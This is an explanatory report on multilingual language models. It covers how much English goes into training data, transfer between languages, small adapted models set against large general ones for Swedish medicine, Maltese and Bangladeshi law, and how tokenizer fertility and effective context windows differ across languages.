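The same team tested whether a high English share harms other languages by training 1.1-billion-parameter models on 30 languages in two sets of runs. In the first, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so every additional English token replaced one in another language. The average loss in the other languages was fairly stable until English reached about 40%, then rose. In the second, the amount of non-English text stayed at 90 billion tokens and the team added English to it. English could then make up 60% of the training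 text without harming the other languages.

A language's share of the training data therefore matters mainly because it affects how much text in that language the model is trained on. A share of 0.07% is 0.7 billion tokens in a training set of one trillion and 10.5 billion in a set of 15 trillion. Someone comparing two models by their Ukrainian shares also needs to know the size of both training sets.

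### Help from related languages

Longpre and colleagues measured how much one language helps another by training 2-billion-parameter models on pairs of languages, half the text in each. They counted the tokens the bilingual model needed to reach the loss of a model trained on the target language alone:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens for the bilingual model / tokens for the single-language model)

The score is 0 if the second language makes no difference, in which case the bilingual model needs twice as many tokens because only half of them are in the target language. The score is positive if the second language helped and negative if it hurt. The team measured scores for 80 language pairs and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table.

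Spanish, Catalan and Portuguese help one another, as do Swedish and Norwegian. English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of the 30 languages in the main comparison, probably because English text on the web is plentiful and varied. Pairs of languages that share a script averaged −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't, so a shared script reduces interference on average but doesn't eliminate it.

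The average transfer scores are negative, even though the negative ψ in the ATLAS formula indicates that languages help one another, because the scores also reflect the bilingual model having to fit two languages into the same number of parameters. Larger models had less interference between badly matched languages, so size can help a small language indirectly by giving the model more capacity for the others.

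Across all pairs, how much training on language A helped with language B had almost no relationship with how much training on B helped with A. Not every small language benefits from training on neighbouring languages, since Urdu and Pashto had negative scores with every other language in the comparison.

Foroutan and colleagues tested this with a group of Slavic languages that included Ukrainian. They added English, Russian or both to the training text. English and Russian were about equally useful when they made up half of the text or less. When they made up 60% or more, leaving little for the other languages, Russian was slightly better. Adding both gave the lowest loss.

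### How ShapleyLaw models transfer

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *ShapleyLaw* that text in one language can affect a model's loss on a language from another family. They trained two models with 684 million parameters on text that was half Chinese. The rest was almost all Spanish in one and almost all Japanese in the other. All three languages belong to different families, but the model with more Japanese was clearly better at predicting Chinese, probably because written Japanese uses many Chinese characters. An earlier law, from *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models* by He and colleagues, assumed that only text from the same language family affects the loss.

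ShapleyLaw gives each training language a weight for how much it helps each target language. The weights come from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Here the languages are the members and the winnings are the reduction in loss. For a target language such as Chinese, the calculation works like this:

1. Take a set of training languages that doesn't include Japanese, and measure the loss in Chinese.
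2. Add Japanese and measure the loss again.
3. Repeat this for every possible set of the other languages, and take a weighted average of the improvements.

With ten languages, an exact calculation would require 1,023 models. Cao and colleagues approximate it with a single training run of a 50-million-parameter model. They then rescale the values so that the most helpful language has a weight of 1, and combine them as

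Θ = p₁t₁ + p₂t₂ + … + pₖtₖ

where p is each language's share of the training text and t is its weight. In an invented example, a mixture contains 10% Ukrainian, with a weight of 1, and 90% of one other language. If the other language has a weight of 0.8, Θ is 0.82. If its weight is 0.5, Θ is 0.55. The predicted loss is

L = (E + A / N^α + B / D^β) · Θ^(−γ)

The part in brackets is the Chinchilla law, where D is now the total text in all languages and E replaces L∞. A higher Θ lowers the loss at every size, and γ determines how strongly.

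Cao and colleagues kept Chinese at 5% of the text and varied the amounts of Spanish and Japanese. ShapleyLaw explained 93% of the variation in the Chinese loss, while the family-based law explained none. The weights changed very little between models of 50 million and 243 million parameters, so a developer may be able to estimate them from a small model before training a large one.

The team then used the law to choose a mixture of ten languages for a 243-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. They compared it with models of the same size, trained on the same amount of text in other proportions:

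| Mixture | English share (%) | Average loss over ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen with ShapleyLaw | 26.0 | 2.41 |
| Equal shares | 10.0 | 2.44 |
| Proportions in Common Crawl | 61.4 | 2.55 |
| Proportions in FineWeb-2, a web dataset | 80.6 | 2.71 |

Parameter count can't explain any of these differences. ShapleyLaw did only slightly better than equal shares, but both did much better than the English-heavy mixtures. The experiments cover languages such as Finnish, Croatian and Malay, which have far more text than Wolof or Nheengatu. Cao and colleagues also excluded random mixtures that gave any language 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable.

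### Small models trained for one language

Small models trained on a single language can predict text better than much larger multilingual ones, which suggests that a shortage of capacity is not the main problem for low-resource languages. In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) trained such models for 350 languages, each with at most 125 million parameters and the equivalent of at most one gigabyte of English text. In 98 of the 204 languages tested, these models predicted translated sentences better than all four multilingual models used for comparison, which had 4.5 to 10 billion parameters.

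The large models compared with Goldfish were trained on very little text in many of the languages tested. BLOOM's training set of 1.61 terabytes contained only 0.07 megabytes of Akan, a language with about eight million speakers. In 43% of its languages, BLOOM's 7.1-billion-parameter version did worse than a table of how often one token follows another. The large models did better where more text was available. XGLM 7.5B, which covers 30 mostly well-resourced languages, did worse than Goldfish in only two of them.

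*SozKZ* (Tukenov, 2026) is a more recent attempt for Kazakh, which has about 22 million speakers. Tukenov trained four models from scratch on the same nine billion tokens of Kazakh and compared them with five multilingual models. The tests were multiple-choice questions on Kazakh culture, a reading test, and sorting texts into seven topics.

| Model | Parameters | Culture (%) | Reading (%) | Topics (%) |
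|---|---|---|---|---|
| SozKZ | 50 million | 22.8 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| SozKZ | 152 million | 24.7 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| SozKZ | 325 million | 28.3 | 27.8 | 25.5 |
| SozKZ | 587 million | 30.3 | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 31.5 | 30.0 | 19.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | 32.0 | 26.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen2.5 | 1.5 billion | 37.1 | 29.9 | 11.8 |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 32.5 | 30.6 | 20.1 |
| Llama 3.2 | 3 billion | 34.2 | 31.7 | 28.4 |
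| Guessing | – | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 |

Tukenov concludes that a small dedicated model can compete with multilingual models two to five times larger. The main evidence is the topic scores, where all four SozKZ models beat every rival except Llama 3.2 3B. But all four score exactly 25.5%, although the largest has 12 times as many parameters as the smallest. Tukenov credits the Kazakh tokenizer, but the accuracies alone can't rule out the simpler possibility that the models gave nearly every text the same label, which would produce the same score at any size.

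The culture questions are better evidence because there are 7,111 of them and the scores vary. On them, the largest SozKZ model scores below all five comparison models, including a slightly smaller Qwen2.5 model. Size helps among the SozKZ models, which share the same training text and tokenizer, but every score is still fairly close to chance.

Nine billion tokens may be too few for this approach. Longpre and colleagues found that a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on one language needed 144 to 283 billion tokens to overtake a multilingual model trained further on that language.

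### English shares and the gap between languages

A few developers publish enough about their training text to compare it with their models' scores. The school arithmetic study by Enevoldsen and colleagues includes four model families from such developers. The gap below is a family's average English score minus its average score in the other 14 languages, and is separate from the study's regression.

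| Family | Stated English share of training text (%) | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | 40 | −20.7 |
| EuroLLM | 50 | 7.0 |
| OLMo 3 | 90 | 25.0 |
| OLMo 2 | 90 | 41.7 |

The families with more English text have larger gaps, which is what we would expect if training-data share mattered. But four families is a very small sample, and each gap has other possible explanations.

Apertus appears to do better in other languages than in English mainly because its 70B model scored unusually low in English. The 40% figure for Apertus may also have the English and non-English shares swapped, since its developers have described about 40% of its training text as non-English.

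EuroLLM's average includes a 1.7-billion-parameter model that Enevoldsen and colleagues left out of their main analysis. That model got almost nothing right in any language, so its gap was only 0.2 points. Without it, the family's average gap is 10.4 points. That average still obscures the results in Marathi, where the two larger EuroLLM models scored only 1.2% and 2.1%.

The two OLMo families have the same stated share of English data but very different gaps. Reasoning mode, which two of the four OLMo 3 models used, and post-training may explain some of the difference. The ceiling effect can also make gaps small. Without reasoning mode, the gap is 4.4 points for Qwen3.5 27B and 5.8 for Gemma 3 27B, both smaller than EuroLLM's.

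Few developers publish language shares, which makes the comparison hard to extend. Outsiders can inspect the training data of only four of the nine model families in the study by Enevoldsen and colleagues, who chose those four partly for that reason. Longpre and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 report was the only one from a large commercial developer to discuss multilingual scaling laws, and it did so only briefly. About 8% of the text in Meta's experiments was not English.

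For most models, a buyer can't find out how much Ukrainian or Swahili text was in the training data. *Apertus* (2025) is an exception. It documents text in 1,811 languages, and its developers released the code needed to rebuild the training set.

### From prediction error to task scores

Scaling laws predict loss, which is averaged over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether a model answers a clinic's question correctly. Suppose one token in a thousand states the correct dose of a drug. If a model's probability for that token rises from 1% to 90%, the model can now answer the question, but its average loss falls by only ln(90)/1000, or 0.0045. Another model's loss could fall by the same amount because it got slightly better at predicting word endings, even if it learned nothing about doses.

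The Goldfish models are smaller than Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B, but slightly outscored them on a grammar test in 74 languages (78.8%, compared with 78.0% and 77.4%). On a reading test in 121 languages, the Goldfish models scored 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The larger models did about as badly on reading, but Gemma 3 1B was clearly better at choosing the right ending for a story.

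Models can also have almost the same loss but different scores. Foroutan and colleagues trained two 3-billion-parameter models on English and 25 other languages. Both models had the same amount of English text and differed only in how the rest was divided among the other languages. Their English losses were 2.678 and 2.675, but the first scored 50.1% on English benchmarks and the second 43.2%. The scores differed by 5.5 to 7.5 points in all five pairs of models trained this way, so the gap is unlikely to be an accident of one run.

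In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed published attempts to predict task scores from loss. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a straight line in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend.

This may be partly because researchers often compare models trained on different text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that loss does track ability when the training text stays the same, even if the size, design or tokenizer changes. If so, loss is a reasonable guide for comparing sizes within one model family but a poor one for comparing models from different developers.

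Cao and colleagues had more success by fitting a separate curve for each combination of task and language. Using models with 1.46 billion parameters, they tested how well loss predicted scores on commonsense questions, stories and pronouns. Loss accounted for 99.6% of the variation in scores on one English test and 99.2% on the Croatian version, but only 67.5% on a Japanese test. To fit such a curve, a developer needs several models' scores on tests in that language, and these are often missing for medicine in Swahili or law in Ukrainian.

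The mixture with the lowest loss may not be the best one for a task. When Cao and colleagues compared mixtures by average loss over ten languages, the English-heavy FineWeb-2 proportions came last. On commonsense questions in five languages, a version of the same mixture with 90.3% English scored 35.5%, slightly above the 34.3% for equal shares. The best mixture, at 35.6%, was 95.7% English. These differences are small and the two comparisons cover different sets of languages, but the scores fit the results on Estonian school exams, where models could use knowledge they had learned in English. More text in a small language makes a model better at that language, but some of what a specialist task requires may come from text in other languages.

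## Small adapted models against large general ones

A developer who can't find more text in a low-resource language can still train an existing model further on the task. Several studies report that small models trained this way match or beat general models many times their size. In most of these comparisons, the small model had worked solutions or labelled examples that the large one never received, so the results are better evidence about training than about size. When researchers adapted models of different sizes in the same way, the larger ones usually still performed better.

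### A 1.2B model on Swedish medical exams

Molavi and colleagues started with LFM2.5-1.2B, a general model with 1.2 billion parameters. It answered 23.5% of their Swedish medical questions correctly, compared with 20.7% for guessing. After further training it scored 52.0%. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 50.6% on the same 9,733 questions with reasoning mode off.

The small model learned from worked solutions written by larger ones. This method is called distillation, and researchers call the larger model the teacher and the smaller one the student. The team prepared the solutions in four steps:

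1. They collected 141,735 English exam questions with known answers, 85% of them from Indian medical entrance exams.
2. GPT-OSS-120B translated the questions into Swedish and flagged translations that might have changed the answer. The team removed those.
3. GPT-OSS-120B solved each question three times in each language, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved it twice.
4. The team kept a solution only if its final answer was correct, and dropped any of unusual length. That left about 1.1 million solutions, half of them to Swedish questions.

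They then trained several versions of the student on different parts of this material:

| Training material | English (%) | Swedish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2 | 23.5 |
| Correct answers only, both languages | 33.2 | 30.7 |
| Solutions to English questions | 49.0 | 14.5 |
| Solutions to Swedish questions | 50.1 | 49.8 |
| Solutions to questions in both languages | 50.5 | 52.0 |

Training the student on correct answers without the reasoning helped only a little. Training it on solutions to English questions made it worse in Swedish, because it failed to finish more than half of its Swedish answers within the length limit. A second student, EuroLLM-1.7B, was originally trained on some Swedish. Training it on English solutions alone raised its Swedish score from 23.5% to 39.4%, and Swedish solutions raised it to 44.5%.

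The larger GPT-OSS-20B does much better against the student with reasoning mode on, scoring 63.7%, almost 12 points more. This is the fairer comparison of ability, since the student also reasons before it answers. The student version trained only on Swedish questions drops from 49.8% to about 43.5% when it has to answer directly.

The original result is still useful for comparing how much memory and computation the models need. The student needs 2.3 gigabytes of memory for its parameters, while GPT-OSS-20B needs 14. Even without reasoning, the larger model uses 1.5 times as much computation per question. A clinic that has only a laptop could therefore use the student and get roughly the same accuracy as the 20B model without reasoning. The student led by 1.0 to 1.3 points across three training runs, but the lead was not statistically significant in any of them after correction for multiple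 comparisons.

A simpler alternative is Qwen3 4B, which scored 57.4% with reasoning on and no Swedish medical training from the team. It needs about eight times as much computation per question as the student because it has more than three times as many parameters and writes longer answers.

### What the student learned

The student gained 28.5 points in Swedish and 13.3 in English. The 15.2-point difference came from closing the gap between the two languages. On the medicine and biology questions from MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark, the untrained student scored 53.6% in English and 22.4% in Swedish. After training it scored 65.0% and 68.2%, although only five training questions came from MMLU. It probably had much of this knowledge already, and training taught it to use that knowledge in Swedish.

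Training the student model barely improved its accuracy on the hardest questions. On 840 items that most models get wrong, its accuracy in Swedish went from 21.3% to 21.9%, about what guessing would give. On the remaining items, it rose from 23.7% to 54.8%.

Both the training and test questions were machine translations, so the student might have learned only translated Swedish. Molavi and colleagues checked this with 3,172 questions written in Swedish for doctors who had trained outside Europe. The student's score rose from 21.3% to 64.8%, so the gain does carry over to original Swedish. Because they didn't give these questions to the larger models, there is no comparison by size on original Swedish exams.

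### Size and the loss from English to Swedish

The same benchmark shows how much accuracy each unadapted model loses when the question is in Swedish instead of English:

| Model | Swedish, reasoning off (%) | Loss (points) | Swedish, reasoning on (%) | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.9 | 7.4 | 70.4 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.5 | 3.7 | 73.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.0 | 3.0 | 78.0 | 0.8 |
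| Qwen3.8 27B | 66.5 | 4.1 | 72.0 | 2.7 |
| MedGemma 27B | 60.5 | 4.0 | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6 | 8.4 | 63.7 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 43.3 | 10.5 | 57.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32.5 | 12.4 | – | – |

With reasoning off, the two smallest models lose 10.5 and 12.4 points, while the four models of 27 to 35 billion parameters lose 3.0 to 4.1. The rank correlation between model size and points lost is −0.73, just short of significance with eight models. The main exception is GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the eight, which loses about twice as much as models a quarter of its size.

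With reasoning on, no model loses more than 2.7 points, and the 4B model loses fewer points than one of the 27B models does. A likely reason is that five of the six reasoning models begin by restating the Swedish question in English. A small model that does poorly when it answers immediately in Swedish can first translate the question and then work in its strongest language.

Larger models still score higher. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 31B scores 20.6 points higher than Qwen3 4B in Swedish. A hospital can therefore reduce the language penalty by turning reasoning on, but a 4B model still has less medical knowledge than a larger one.

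### Labelled examples in Maltese

Small models have their clearest advantage on narrow tasks with plenty of training examples. In *MELABenchv1*, Micallef and Borg (2025) used only prompts to test 55 open models with 0.3 to 15 billion parameters on 11 tasks in Maltese, such as sorting news articles by topic, summarising EU laws and translating from English. For comparison, they trained three models of 126 to 300 million parameters separately on each task, with between 595 labelled sentences and a million translated ones.

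On all nine tasks that had training examples, the best of the three small models beat every prompted model. The 300-million-parameter mT5-Small got a perfect score on judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, although Micallef and Borg suspect this test is too easy. The prompted models did worst when they had to write Maltese, and many scored close to zero.

Among the prompted models, exposure to Maltese in training mattered most, especially in the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. The two best models, Aya-101 and mT0-XXL, had both seen Maltese and have about 13 billion parameters each. EuroLLM's 1.7B version was also among the best at writing Maltese. Larger models scored slightly better overall, but the correlation weakened or reversed when Micallef and Borg left out the models trained on Maltese.

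Training a small model takes a modest amount of computation at the start. Training BERTu, the 126-million-parameter Maltese model, on one task is estimated to take about as much computation as 300 requests to Llama 3 8B. After that, each answer from BERTu takes less than a thousandth as much computation as one from Llama 3 8B.

The main test stopped at 15 billion parameters, so these results don't show how a small model compares with a very large one. A limited extra test compared GPT-4o with the small trained models and gave mixed results. A court registry that sorts thousands of documents into fixed categories could reasonably use a model like BERTu. But the registry would have to train another model for every new task, and BERTu can't write a summary.

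Reading scanned documents is another narrow task. Amini (2026), a company that builds AI for developing countries, reports that its 2B model Soma-1X Lite scored 84.7 on a public test of converting documents into text, ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. It also reports that Soma had the lowest error rate across ten African languages, but that comparison covers only five open models. The announcement therefore gives no evidence that Soma reads Yoruba or Wolof documents better than the large commercial models.

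### Bar exams in Bangladesh

A law firm could give a small model the relevant statutes instead of relying on what the model learned in training. Mahadi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, tested this with three sizes of Qwen3.5. They trained each on 1,948 questions and answers about Bangladeshi law in English and Bangla, with the relevant sections of law in the prompt. They then gave the models the 2022 and 2023 bar exams in both languages, with and without sections found by a search program.

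The 0.8B model went from 2 correct answers out of 100 to 34 on the 2022 exam in English, using a program that searches by meaning. On the Bangla version, with the same program, it went from 1 to 8. A question counted only if the model got it right in all three runs. When two out of three were enough, the English score rose from 32 to 53, a gain of 21 points instead of 32, so some of the improvement under the stricter rule came from steadier answers.

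Averaged over both exams and all the search conditions, the strict scores were:

| Qwen3.5 model | English before | English after | Bangla before | Bangla after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 2.7 | 22.8 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
| 2B | 16.3 | 23.2 | 3.7 | 12.5 |
| 4B | 38.2 | 32.3 | 15.7 | 17.3 |

After legal training, the 4B model improved slightly in Bangla and got worse in English, with no significant change overall. The 4B model without legal training did better than the 2B model with it in both languages, so moving from 2B to 4B helped more than the training did.

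Training mainly taught the smaller models to use the law when it was supplied, which the 4B model could already do. Before training, supplying the law lowered the 0.8B model's score by 1.0 point on average and raised the 2B model's by 0.8. After training, it raised their scores by 8.1 and 7.6 points. It raised the untrained 4B model's score by 6.6 points.

The training also reduced the share of Bangla questions that the models answered mostly in English, from between 44% and 53% to less than 1% at every model size.

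Legal training may still help a 4B model. Mahadi and colleagues chose the training settings for the 0.8B model and reused them for the other two, which they suspect caused some of the losses in English. They also ran GPT-OSS-120B once, without training it, as a rough reference. Even a model of that size got most of the Bangla exam questions wrong, scoring between 36 and 43. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the others, because it needed only one correct answer per question and the other models needed three out of three.

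### When the larger model is adapted too

Yang and colleagues trained four small models on GlobMed, their collection of medical questions and texts, which is also the source of their 12-language medical benchmark. Qwen3 4B's score rose from 43.8% to 62.2%, and MedGemma 4B's from 42.0% to 57.3%. Some scores in low-resource languages more than tripled.

The trained Qwen3 4B therefore beats Gemma 3 27B, which scored 58.8%. But Google has made a medical version of that model too:

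| Base model | Extra training | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Google's medical training | 37.7 | 42.0 |
| MedGemma 4B | GlobMed | 42.0 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | GlobMed | 43.8 | 62.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google's medical training | 58.8 | 64.8 |

MedGemma 27B scores 2.6 points higher than the best 4B model in the table, even without GlobMed training. Google's medical training added 4.3 points to the 4B Gemma and 6.0 to the 27B, so the gap grew slightly. Nobody has reported how GlobMed training would affect a 27B model. It might gain less than the 4B models did because it starts from a higher score, but any gain would extend its lead over them.

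Medical training doesn't always help. HuatuoGPT-o1 7B did worse than the Qwen2.5 model it came from, and OpenBioLLM did worse than the original Llama at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. So neither a label such as "medical model" nor a high parameter count guarantees good performance.

The Bangladeshi results support the same conclusion, since the models' performance followed the same order by size before and after training. The Nheengatu translation experiment is a partial exception because the larger model was no better at writing legal text in Nheengatu.

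### Language skills and specialist knowledge

In *Kakugo*, Devine, Sanni and colleagues (2026) present an automatic way to adapt a small model to a language, and apply it to 54 low-resource languages. GPT-OSS-120B generated questions and requests in the target language, answered them, and translated existing English conversations. The team then trained IBM's Granite 4 Micro, which has about 3 billion parameters, on this data. They estimate the total cost at under $50 per language.

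The trained models improved much more at handling the language than at answering exam questions:

| Test | Average gain over the original model |
|---|---|
| Translation into the language (chrF++) | 13.1 |
| Reading comprehension | 9.9 points |
| Sorting texts by topic | 8.8 points |
| Translation into English (chrF++) | 8.5 |
| School and professional knowledge | 1.9 points |

In Amharic, for example, the score for classifying texts rose from 26.4% to 51.2%, but the score for knowledge rose only from 27.9% to 29.4%, where guessing gives 25%. The Estonian-tuned Llama likewise made large gains in grammar but small ones on school exams. A 3B model may be good enough for a chat assistant in Amharic, but it is unlikely to do well on medical questions.

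Kakugo also reports a newer result for Maltese, in which the trained model beat the original on all four Maltese tests. Devine and colleagues didn't compare their model with the small models from MELABench or with larger general ones, so the result isn't evidence that a 3B model is enough for Maltese.

The method helped least where the original model was already good, as in Telugu, where the trained model improved on only one of five tests. The amount of training material also mattered. In the team's smaller experiments, with an average of 6.5 million tokens per language, most versions were no better than the original model at reading and were worse at translating into the language. The full sets, with 23 to 77 million tokens, produced the clear gains.

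### Morena and other claims from developers

In September 2026 the South African company Vambo AI released Morena, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. According to allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026), the company trained it from scratch for 12 African languages, English and French. Udinmwen (2026), in *Africa's AI moment has arrived*, reported that Morena beats models eight times its size from Google, Meta and Alibaba.

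The test behind this claim measures how well a model predicts text. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *非洲本土AI模型MORENA問世 擊敗科技巨頭展現成本效益*, gives Morena's result as 1.408 bits per byte, the best of 26 models. Bits per byte is a version of the loss that allows for different tokenizers:

bits per byte = (number of tokens × average loss) / (number of bytes × ln 2)

Lower scores are better. A model that gave each next byte of the text a probability of about 38% would score 1.408.

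Morena was tested against models including a 12B version of Google's Gemma, which Morena's developers say needs about 11 times as much computation. 葉 names no outside organisation that ran or checked the test. Predicting Shona or Zulu text better is an achievement for a model of this size, but it doesn't show that Morena can answer legal or medical questions in those languages.

The most informative rival is Lugha-Llama-8B, because its developers also adapted it to African languages. *Lugha-Llama* (Buzaaba, Wettig and colleagues) describes it as a version of Llama 3.1 8B with further training on these languages. A second post, also titled *Lugha-Llama*, reports that this training added up to 8 points on AfriMMLU, a knowledge test. Morena predicted text better than Lugha-Llama-8B in eight of its 12 languages, with about a fifth of the parameters. This is some evidence that a small model can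 predict text better than a larger one even when both have had special training. However, the two models had different training data and tokenizers, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, similarly reports that the 4B and 12B versions of MamayLM, its Ukrainian model, beat open models up to five times larger on Ukrainian tests. The Estonian results make this plausible, but general tests of Ukrainian are a poor substitute for Ovcharov's court decisions, and nobody has published MamayLM's results on those.

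### How much small models depend on larger ones

Most of these small models could not have reached their scores without help from much larger ones:

| Project | What larger models contributed |
|---|---|
| Swedish medicine | Translated the training questions and wrote the solutions |
| GlobMed | Translated the medical questions and texts |
| Bangladeshi law | Put the statutes into a structured format and helped write the questions |
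| Kakugo | Wrote the questions and answers and translated the conversations |

The Maltese models are an exception because they were trained mainly on existing datasets. That is possible when a country has years of labelled news articles and translated EU laws. For many other languages, a large model is the only affordable source of training material.

A student model can remain well behind its teacher after training. GPT-OSS-120B, the main teacher in the Swedish study, scores 70.4% in Swedish with reasoning on. Training closed about three fifths of the gap between the 1.2B student's starting score and that level. The team also needed the correct answer to every question to filter out bad solutions, and a field without a large bank of past exam questions would lack this filter.

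Mistakes in translation can also get into the training data. Molavi and colleagues checked their Swedish test questions, which GPT-5.4 had translated, and found that about 16% needed a correction or had an error they couldn't settle. They did not check the training questions this thoroughly. Language models cover Swedish fairly well, and the error rate would probably be higher in Wolof.

Distillation may not be possible for the smallest languages. Devine and colleagues warn that Kakugo will fail if the teacher doesn't know the language, and they chose most of their 54 languages partly to avoid this problem. A community whose language is missing from the large models can't get a good small model from them for $50. It first has to produce its own texts, as the translators of the Brazilian constitution did for Nheengatu.

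## Tokenizer measurements and accuracy

Text in a low-resource language usually takes more tokens than the same text in English, so less of it fits into a prompt. Many researchers suspect that poor tokenization also makes models less accurate. If so, a small model with a good tokenizer could beat a larger model with a bad one. The effect on accuracy is much harder to measure than the number of extra tokens, because the languages that tokenizers split most also tend to have the least training text.

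### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

A developer trains the tokenizer on a sample of text before training the model. Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by joining pieces that often occur side by side:

1. A fixed rule divides the text into chunks, usually words.
2. The vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes, the units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, a Ukrainian letter two and a Nepali letter three.
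3. The program finds the most common pair of neighbouring pieces within the chunks, joins them into a new piece, and adds it to the vocabulary.
4. It repeats the third step until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer has chosen.

Other methods select pieces differently, but *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that frequency mainly determines which pieces enter the vocabulary. If most of the sample is English, English pairs fill most of the vocabulary. A word like "court" soon becomes a single token, while a common Ukrainian legal term may never occur often enough to become one.

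Ovcharov (2026), in *The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages*, shows how several tokenizers split the Ukrainian word for "responsibility" or "liability", here in Latin letters:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 256,000 | vid · povi · dal · nist | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 128,000 | vid · povid · al · nist | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 128,000 | v · id · pov · i · da · l · ni · st | 8 |
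| Qwen3 | 151,000 | v · i · d · pov · i · d · aln · i · st | 9 |

Qwen3 has a larger vocabulary than Llama 3.3 but needs more than twice as many tokens, so vocabulary size doesn't explain the difference. Over 12 legal terms, Llama 3.3 averages 3.6 tokens per term and Qwen3 averages 6.6. Ovcharov attributes the difference to Qwen and DeepSeek training their tokenizers mainly on English and Chinese, which left few entries for Ukrainian.

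This example doesn't support Ovcharov's further claim that the efficient tokenizers keep the meaningful parts of words intact. The parts of the word are vid-povid-aln-ist. Qwen3's nine tokens break at every one of those boundaries, while Gemma 2's token "dal" crosses one. Arnett and Bergen (2024), in *Why do language models perform worse for morphologically complex languages?*, also found no evidence that splitting words at such boundaries explains why models do worse in some languages.

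Scarce text is not the only reason for high fertility. In *Vowel Signs Are Not Letters*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) built a tokenizer for Nepali and English that used about 4.4 tokens per Nepali word. Adding more Nepali to its training text didn't change that number.

The cause was the rule in step 1, a widely used one inherited from GPT-2 that treats a word as an unbroken run of letters. Nepali script writes most vowels as marks attached to a consonant, and the Unicode standard doesn't class these marks as letters, so the rule cuts Nepali words at every vowel mark. Step 3 can't join pieces from different chunks, so the cuts are permanent. Raising the Nepali share of the text from 5% to 95% changed fertility by only 1.7% under this rule, compared with 33.9% under a corrected one.

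The correction alone reduced fertility from 4.78 to 1.58 at equal shares of Nepali and English. Regmi and colleagues found the letters-only rule in 63.3% of the popular text-generation models they could classify. High fertility in Hindi, Bengali or Nepali is therefore weak evidence that a developer used little text in that language.

### Fertility across languages and kinds of text

Ovcharov measured six tokenizers on the same sentences in 25 European languages. These are some of the results, in tokens per word:

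| Language | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.23 | 1.21 | 1.25 |
| German | 1.76 | 1.55 | 1.98 |
| Polish | 2.25 | 1.88 | 2.60 |
| Ukrainian | 2.66 | 2.16 | 3.62 |
| Estonian | 2.78 | 2.40 | 3.08 |
| Greek | 3.09 | 2.29 | 5.73 |
| Maltese | 3.10 | 2.61 | 3.39 |

The choice of tokenizer makes a large difference in Greek and very little in English. Greek is near the bottom of the table mainly because Qwen3's tokenizer needs 5.73 tokens per word, while the other five average about 2.6.

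A Ukrainian translation usually has fewer words than the English original, because Ukrainian has no articles and often uses word endings where English uses prepositions. These figures therefore don't measure how many tokens the same content takes in each language. Ovcharov divides 2.66 by 1.23 and concludes that the same content takes about 2.2 times as many tokens in Ukrainian, but the true ratio is probably lower.

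Within one language, fertility is a reliable way to compare tokenizers. On Ukrainian court decisions, it ranges from 2.43 for Llama 4 Maverick to 3.90 for Qwen3 32B. Ovcharov also tested six tokenizers on Ukrainian news and Wikipedia articles, and they ranked in the same order on both. A law firm can therefore get a good idea of which tokenizer is most efficient from any ordinary Ukrainian text.

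Ovcharov originally reported 3.605 tokens per word for Amazon's Nova Pro on legal text, but his later paper gives 2.850 and cites the original. The higher figure is probably correct, because the original paper also reports 2.07 characters per token for Nova Pro. Multiplying the two gives about 7.5 characters per word, the same as for the other models.

The discrepancy affects the claim that rankings are stable. Six models have figures for both legal text and news, and the rank correlation between the two is 1.00 if Nova Pro's legal figure is 3.605 and 0.83 if it is 2.850. Ovcharov reports a correlation above 0.97, which is consistent only with 3.605.

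### The effective context window

A context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can handle at once. Developers advertise a single number, but the amount of text that fits depends on the language. Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, express this as an effective context window:

effective window = nominal window / token ratio

The token ratio is the number of tokens a text takes in the language divided by the number its English version takes. Because it compares translations of the same text, differences in word length between the languages don't distort it.

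Roy and colleagues translated 120 short texts about Python programming into five languages. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, Bengali had an average token ratio of 1.56. For a nominal window of 128,000 tokens, this gives

128,000 / 1.56 ≈ 82,000

The context window therefore holds as much content in Bengali as 82,000 tokens would in English. With Qwen2.5's tokenizer, the ratio is 4.50, and the window holds the equivalent of only about 28,000 English tokens.

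Legal or medical text may tokenize less efficiently than these programming texts, which keep error names and code in English. The longer passages written mostly in Bengali script had a ratio of 1.79 with GPT-4o's tokenizer, which lowers the effective context window to about 72,000 tokens.

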